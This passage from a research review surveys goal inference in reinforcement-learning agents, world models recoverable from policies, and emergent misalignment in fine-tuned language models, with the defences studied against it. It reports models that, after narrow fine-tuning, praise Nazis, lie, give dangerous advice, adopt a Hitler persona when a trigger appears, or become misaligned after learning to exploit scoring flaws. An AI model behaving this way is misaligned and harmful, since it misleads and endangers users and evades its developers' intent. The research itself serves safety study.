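These weights might evaluate how well each action serves a particular goal, or they might just strengthen a reflex, such as attacking any cow that comes into view. The author considers the results inconclusive on whether the agent has goal information that one can change, but thinks reflexes are more likely than long-term planning. Each goal also seemed to have separate weights, with no single place where one could insert an arbitrary goal. All the rewards were for things that were useful in the original game, so the agent had probably already learned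 something about each of them. The method also can't discover an unknown goal, because it starts with a reward that the researcher has chosen.

### When a policy must contain a world model

The Craftax agent may have had no planner, but there is a firmer theoretical result about another part of a general agent, its world model. Richens and colleagues prove that this model can be recovered from the agent's policy, and they bound the recovered model's error. They define a goal's *depth* as the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth *n* if its chance of achieving each goal of that depth or less is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

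The environment must have finitely many states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and its transition probabilities must not change. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the policy determines an estimate *P̂* with

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For *P* = 0.8, δ = 0.1 and *n* = 101, the error is at most about 0.06. The same bound holds for an agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, if *n* is 901. So even an unreliable agent must have a good model if it can handle long enough sequences. The bound is much weaker for rare events. If *P* is 0.001, with δ = 0.1 and *n* = 101, the error can be nearly five times the true probability.

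To see how the procedure works, suppose the corridor's floor is slippery, so that stepping right from cell 2 succeeds with an unknown probability *p*. The observer gives the agent a goal that amounts to a bet. It must go to cell 2 and step right ten times, returning after each attempt. It wins in either of two ways:

- its very first action is "left", and at most *r* of the ten attempts succeed
- its very first action is "right", and more than *r* of them succeed

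The agent's first action therefore reveals which result it is betting on. The observer poses the question for each *r* from 0 to 10 and notes where the bet changes. If *p* is 0.8, a perfect agent bets on "more than *r*" up to *r* = 7, and on "at most *r*" from *r* = 8. The observer can then infer that *p* is between about 0.74 and 0.84. More attempts would narrow the range. An imperfect agent may change its bet too early or too late, but a large error would make it fail too often.

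The theorem does not cover short-sighted agents, whose goals must all be achieved immediately after the first action. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for such goals reveals nothing definite about the transition probabilities. If stepping right gives the best chance of reaching cell 3, a short-sighted agent steps right whether that chance is 60% or 99%. The exact probability affects the agent's choice only when its goal is a longer sequence of sub-goals.

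The original corridor agent's policy is similarly uninformative, although the agent isn't short-sighted in this sense. Stepping right in cells 0 to 3 is best whether a step succeeds 99% of the time or 10%, so nobody could recover that probability from the policy. An agent with a single narrow job may not need a detailed world model.

Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The theorem shows that the information is in the policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

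*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and to environments they can only partly see. For random agents, the proof requires δ to be below ½. This limit makes sense because an agent that tossed a coin to choose its bet and then played perfectly would win at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes's version also requires the agent to handle only goals with two alternatives, whereas a goal such as "at most eight successes in ten attempts" is a list of over a thousand acceptable sequences.

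### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Observers sometimes have both a specialised model and the general model it was made from. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 fine-tuned language models with their originals. Twenty had learned false facts about a subject such as baking, and six had learned a secret word for a guessing game. Another six gave bad medical, financial or sporting advice and had become misaligned more generally. The last had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

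The researchers gave each pair of models 10,000 pieces of text unrelated to the fine-tuning, and calculated the average difference between their activations on each of the first five tokens. They then translated these differences into words, which included "stocks", "options" and "investments" for a model trained on risky financial advice. They also amplified a difference and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary questions. With this change, the cat-loving model's joke about a barista and a physicist included a "cozy cat coffee".

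An automated investigator based on OpenAI's GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had been trained to do. It could also question both models. Another language model graded the investigator's answers from 1 to 5. A 2 generally meant the investigator had found the broad objective, and higher grades required details.

| What the investigator had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
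| Traces and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Traces and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| No traces and 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always favouring words about baking. To test this, they removed the difference from the fine-tuned activations of three models. All three got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. The result for the third was unclear because almost any such change disrupted it.

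Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces considerably, even at one part in ten. With equal amounts of both, the investigator's average grade never rose above 2. Mixing also made some models learn the false facts less well. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistically easy test cases for such methods. They add that using language models as graders introduces noise, and that it remains unclear how the traces arise.

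The traces are also better evidence of the training data's subject than of what the model learned to do. For the models that gave bad advice, naming the subject was enough for a grade of 2. A model trained to recommend risky investments and one trained to warn against them might both produce the words "stocks" and "options", even though they would give a customer opposite advice.

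## Which goals agents acquire from narrow training

When several goals fit an agent's training equally well, an observer may have no way to choose between them, but the agent will still behave in some particular way when the goals require different actions. Researchers can observe this behaviour by training agents on a narrow task and then testing them in new situations. Early work concentrated on failures such as *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent acts competently in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin is an example. Rohin Shah and colleagues argued in 2022 that this can happen even when the designers have specified the reward correctly.

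In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ask more broadly whether someone who knows an agent's training history can predict which goals, intended or not, it will pursue in new situations.

### Mazes with coloured shapes

Brown and Young trained agents to find an object, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Each agent saw the maze as a picture, earned a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other move. The maze contained no other objects, so an agent would have earned the same reward whether its goal was "go to red crosses", "go to crosses", "go to red things" or "go to any object".

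The objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring), which makes 12 combinations. The researchers trained one agent on each combination. They then made eight copies of every agent and trained each copy further on a different red or black object, which gave another 96 agents. Later they added 190 agents with other training histories, many of which included a second object that gave no reward, bringing the total to 298.

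The researchers tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair. They recorded which object the agent reached first, if it reached either within 200 steps. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that no agent had learned to reach.

To summarise an agent's choices, they gave each object a score using the Elo system, which ranks chess players. If objects *A* and *B* have scores *V<sub>A</sub>* and *V<sub>B</sub>*, the agent should choose *A* with probability

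$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}.$$

A lead of 200 points means the agent chooses *A* about 76% of the time. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores identified the favoured object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties.

Training did not reward agents for avoiding circular preferences, so an agent could easily have favoured crosses over rings, rings over pluses and pluses over crosses, which no set of scores can fit. The result means that a goal, expressed as one number per object, predicts these agents well in situations their training never covered.

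### Shape, colour and earlier goals

The researchers then averaged the scores of all objects that share a feature. The agent trained on a red cross strongly favoured crosses over red objects. Shape generally mattered more than colour, with the cross having the most influence and black the least. Brown and Young point out that this agrees with earlier findings that convolutional neural networks, the kind of image-processing network they used, tend to classify pictures by shape. Black has a further disadvantage because the maze walls are also black. The experiments used only one type of network, so they don't show whether another type would favour colour.

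One exception was the agent trained on a red diamond, which strongly favoured red objects and only weakly favoured diamonds. Another agent with the same kind of task and the same reward mostly followed shape, so one could not have predicted this difference from a description of the task.

Early goals also persisted. An agent that learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses still favoured blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. Its second set of mazes contained nothing blue and no diamonds, so its old preferences never reduced its reward.

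The outcome differed when the two goals shared a feature. An agent that learned red diamonds and then red crosses came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. An agent that already heads for red things can find a red cross without paying attention to its shape. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore considerably change the agent's final preferences.

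### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young's method for predicting preferences, *latent policy gradients*, uses a small simulation of training instead of the full network, which has 4.8 million parameters. The simulation tracks ten numbers, written *w*. A list of ones and zeros, φ, records an object's colour and shape, and the object's value is

$$v = \phi \cdot S w.$$

The matrix *S* determines how quickly each feature gains value and how training on one feature affects the others. The simulated agent goes to the goal, instead of doing nothing, with probability *e<sup>v</sup>*/(1 + *e<sup>v</sup>*). Each training stage adjusts *w* to increase this probability, but a bonus for randomness, with weight τ, keeps it below 1. If no other object is present, the adjustment ends when the goal's value reaches 1/τ, which gives

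$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - v}{\lVert S^\top \phi \rVert^2}\, S^\top \phi.$$

Training raises the goal's value to 1/τ and divides the increase among the goal's features according to their strength.

A simplified example shows how this accounts for the agents' behaviour. Suppose that crosses gain value twice as fast as red and diamonds do, that no feature affects another, that all values start at 0, and that 1/τ is 1.5. (The fitted figure is about 1.43.)

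| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the third row, the red cross is already worth 0.75 when the second stage begins, because it is red. The cross shape gets two thirds of the missing 0.75. The diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage changes it. If the red cross comes first, the cross shape ends up with twice the value.

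The real *S* also lets features affect one another. For example, training on crosses lowers the value of rings. Brown and Young fitted *S*, τ and a starting value (57 numbers in all) once for all 298 agents. The table compares the resulting predictions with alternatives. The error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and observed choices.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Treat every outcome as equally likely | 0.368 |
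| Consider only the last training stage | 0.204 |
| Ignore the order of the stages | 0.153 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
| Fit feature values to each agent's own choices | 0.125 |

The last row is a limit on the performance of any method that adds up the values of separate features. Latent policy gradients come fairly close to this limit without using the particular agent's choices. They identified the favoured object in 87.7% of pairs, or 79.0% when the researchers excluded episodes where the agent reached neither object. When fitted only to agents with one training stage, the method still predicted the two-stage agents far better than chance.

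Knowing the earlier stage clearly helps, but knowing the order of the stages adds very little. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for a small part of the variation, and that their model may not capture them fully. They trained each agent only once, with a single learning algorithm and at most two stages.

### Emergent misalignment

Language models also go through several stages of training, and the last is often narrow. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues named this effect *emergent misalignment*. It did not appear when the users in the training data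 asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class.

Before publishing, the researchers asked experts to predict the result. The answers showed that it was highly unexpected, according to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that would have predicted it.

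In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why training on narrow harmful data can make a model broadly misaligned. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The rules "give harmful answers to medical questions" and "give harmful answers" fit such data equally well. The fine-tuned model gave bad advice in about 60% of its answers to medical questions, and about 40% of its answers to general questions were misaligned.

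Anti-unifying the examples would have kept the medical subject, since it never varied. Fine-tuning largely dropped it, as a preference for short rules would.

The researchers then tried to make a model learn only the narrow rule. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't work, because removing the misalignment completely took about twelve good examples for every bad one, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

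A penalty did work. The researchers wrote matching questions on other subjects, with good and bad answers, and penalised the fine-tuned model whenever the probabilities it assigned to these answers differed from the original model's. The quantity to minimise was

$$\text{loss on bad medical advice} + \lambda \times \text{divergence from the original model on other subjects}.$$

With a large enough penalty weight λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a smaller λ, some models also seemed free of general misalignment until the researchers scaled up the changes from fine-tuning. Those models had learned the general rule, and the penalty had suppressed it.

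A model can therefore learn the narrow rule, so the researchers compared the two solutions to see why ordinary training doesn't arrive at it. They measured *efficiency* by scaling each solution's changes to the model up and down and recording the loss on the training data at each size. The general solution achieved a lower loss with a smaller change. They measured *stability* by replacing part of each change *x* with random noise *y* at right angles to it,

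$$x' = \sqrt{1 - \varepsilon^2}\; x + \varepsilon y,$$

and increasing ε. The loss rose faster for the narrow solution. Both results held for three kinds of fine-tuning, from adding a single vector to training a much larger set of weights.

Finally, they took a model that had learned the narrow solution and kept training it on the same medical data without the penalty. It went back to the general solution. Adding the penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually produced the narrow solution, but only under constant pressure.

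Surprisingly, the general solution fits the medical data better than the narrow one. One possible reason is that the training loss is high for confident mistakes. Suppose a generally misaligned model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. A narrow model first has to recognise that a question is medical. Suppose it does so 95% of the time, and gives the bad answer a probability of 0.6 when it succeeds and 0.001 when it fails. Its average loss is about 0.83, because the rare failures outweigh its better performance on the other questions. But language models are good at recognising medical questions, and a narrow model could treat doubtful cases as medical, so it isn't clear that such failures are common enough to matter.

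Even if this explanation is right, it leaves open why a language model has such a broad and readily available concept of misalignment. Soligo and colleagues' comparison suggests that the concept comes from the model's original training on large amounts of text.

### How general is the general solution?

Emergent misalignment is stronger on questions that resemble the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this with 822 questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activations for each question lay from its average activations for the training data. The correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Because the distance is measured on the original model, one can partly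 predict before fine-tuning which questions will draw harmful answers.

The form of the data mattered as well as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the substance the same. The rewritten data caused less misalignment in every case they tested, by an average of 52.5%. The test questions were closer in form to requests for advice, which explains why turning advice into code weakened the effect, but less easily explains why turning code into advice did too.

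Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different datasets converge on the same direction in their activations, which researchers can remove to reduce misalignment. Li and colleagues found very similar directions for medical and financial advice, but almost no similarity between medical advice and insecure code. In one model trained on bad medical advice, 4.5% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. Removing that model's own direction reduced this to 1.3%, while removing the direction from an insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. There may be no single direction for misalignment, but models trained on datasets of a similar form seem to share one.

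Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained a model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the model's misalignment, and the second round of risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid improvement largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. Much of the apparent change in the model's values depended on the length of the answers in its training data.

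### Changing the outcome

If the training data fit several generalisations, a developer can try to influence which one the model learns. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) compares several ways of trying to prevent general misalignment while letting the model learn the narrow task, even when that task is itself harmful.

A *divergence penalty* keeps the model's outputs close to the original model's. *Persona steering* adds an "evil" direction to the model's activations during training, so that fitting the data requires less change to the weights in that direction. An *inoculation prompt* is an instruction such as "You are an evil, malicious assistant" that the developer includes during training and removes afterwards, so that giving bad answers is consistent with following instructions. The developer can also mix in ordinary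 helpful conversations, here equal to 5% of the harmful data. The table shows the results of training a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice.

| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| Divergence penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| Persona steering | 0.2% | 29.7% |
| Inoculation prompt | 9.8% | 52.5% |
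| Random conversations mixed in | 4.4% | 52.0% |
| Selected conversations mixed in | 1.5% | 52.4% |

For the last row, Kaczér and colleagues chose conversations that the original model predicted well and deliberately misaligned models predicted badly. They also dropped refusals, which had made the model's answers less coherent. The selected conversations are evidence against the general rule but not the medical one, so they distinguish between two rules that had coincided in training. The figures come from single runs, and the rankings varied between datasets. The amount of misalignment varied too. Without any intervention, 4% of the same model's general answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 26% after training on bad security advice.

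These results seem more favourable to mixing than Soligo and colleagues' experiments, partly because those experiments aimed for no general misalignment at all. Random mixing still left 4.4% here. Soligo and colleagues also applied their penalty to other subjects, while Kaczér and colleagues applied theirs to the fine-tuning data itself, which made it harder for the model to learn anything unusual. In a test of algebra with the operators' meanings swapped, the model solved about 30% of the easiest problems after ordinary fine-tuning and none with the penalty. Strong persona steering interfered with reinforcement learning. When the researchers used it to teach a model arithmetic, accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without steering but fell to 38% with strong steering.

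A more targeted penalty acts on particular features inside the network. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) identified 20 features that could both cause misalignment in a normal model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They penalised fine-tuning for pushing these features in the harmful direction. Features found using bad financial advice also worked in other domains. Across six domains, the method reduced general misalignment by an average of 93%, while performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%.

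With longer training, however, the misalignment gradually returned, even under a strong penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that the model had begun to use other features, at the same layer or earlier, for the same purpose. Penalising those features as well kept misalignment lower. This fits the finding that the general solution is more stable, since continued training tends to return the model to it.

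Another option is to stop training early. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that, in the runs where misalignment appeared, models had already learned 93% of the insecure-code task on average. Misalignment's greater stability evidently doesn't mean it is learned first. In one run, though, the model had learned only 75% of the task when misalignment appeared, so stopping in time can mean giving up a good part of the task.

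### Misalignment that depends on context

A model that rarely gives misaligned answers to general questions may still not have learned the narrow rule. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether misalignment would reappear when a question contained a reminder of the training data. They asked models trained on insecure code the usual questions but told them to format their answers as Python code. For models whose training data contained requests for insecure code for teaching, they added a note about preparing a class.

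| Training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversations (GPT-4o) | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations (GPT-4o) | near 0 | 0.4% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | near 0 | 7.1% |

The models had learned a third rule, wider than "write insecure code" but narrower than "be harmful". In another experiment, the training data contained recipes, and every fish recipe included poison. When one recipe in five was poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. These misaligned answers were worse than anything in the training data, so the model wasn't simply repeating that data.

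Inoculation prompts had a similar weakness, because the instruction itself could become the trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on 90 harmless facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a favourite composer, all in an unusual answer format. The model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten runs. When they restored the instruction at test time, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back. Results varied widely between runs, and a different inoculation prompt left a much narrower trigger.

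Training on the model's own outputs weakened the effect in some models. GPT-4.1 was trained to give false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to do so. When the test questions came with the same instruction, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. This improvement matters in practice because reinforcement learning usually trains a model on its own outputs. However, the same change did not help Qwen3-32B, another of the models tested.

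### Shaping what comes before

A developer can also change the training that comes before the narrow task, as with the maze agents. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves inoculation to this earlier stage. After later fine-tuning on risky advice, one model trained this way gave misaligned answers to 17% of questions outside that domain, compared with 41% for a model without the earlier stage. Misalignment within the domain fell from 49% to 21%, so the method suppressed the narrow behaviour about as much as the general behaviour. An ordinary inoculation prompt worked better within the domain and about equally well outside it.

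Some earlier stages of training have no lasting effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studies fine-tuning on invented documents, which can make a model behave as if it believes what they state. This fine-tuning did not prevent general misalignment when the model later learned to exploit flaws in how its work was scored, but inoculation prompting reduced the misalignment.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes mixing a model's reports about itself into its narrow training data. For GPT-4.1 trained to express unpopular tastes in art and music, this prevented misalignment better than mixing in ordinary conversations or using an inoculation prompt. How a model or agent generalises therefore depends on its architecture, its earlier training and the details of the data, and may not be what the designers intended.
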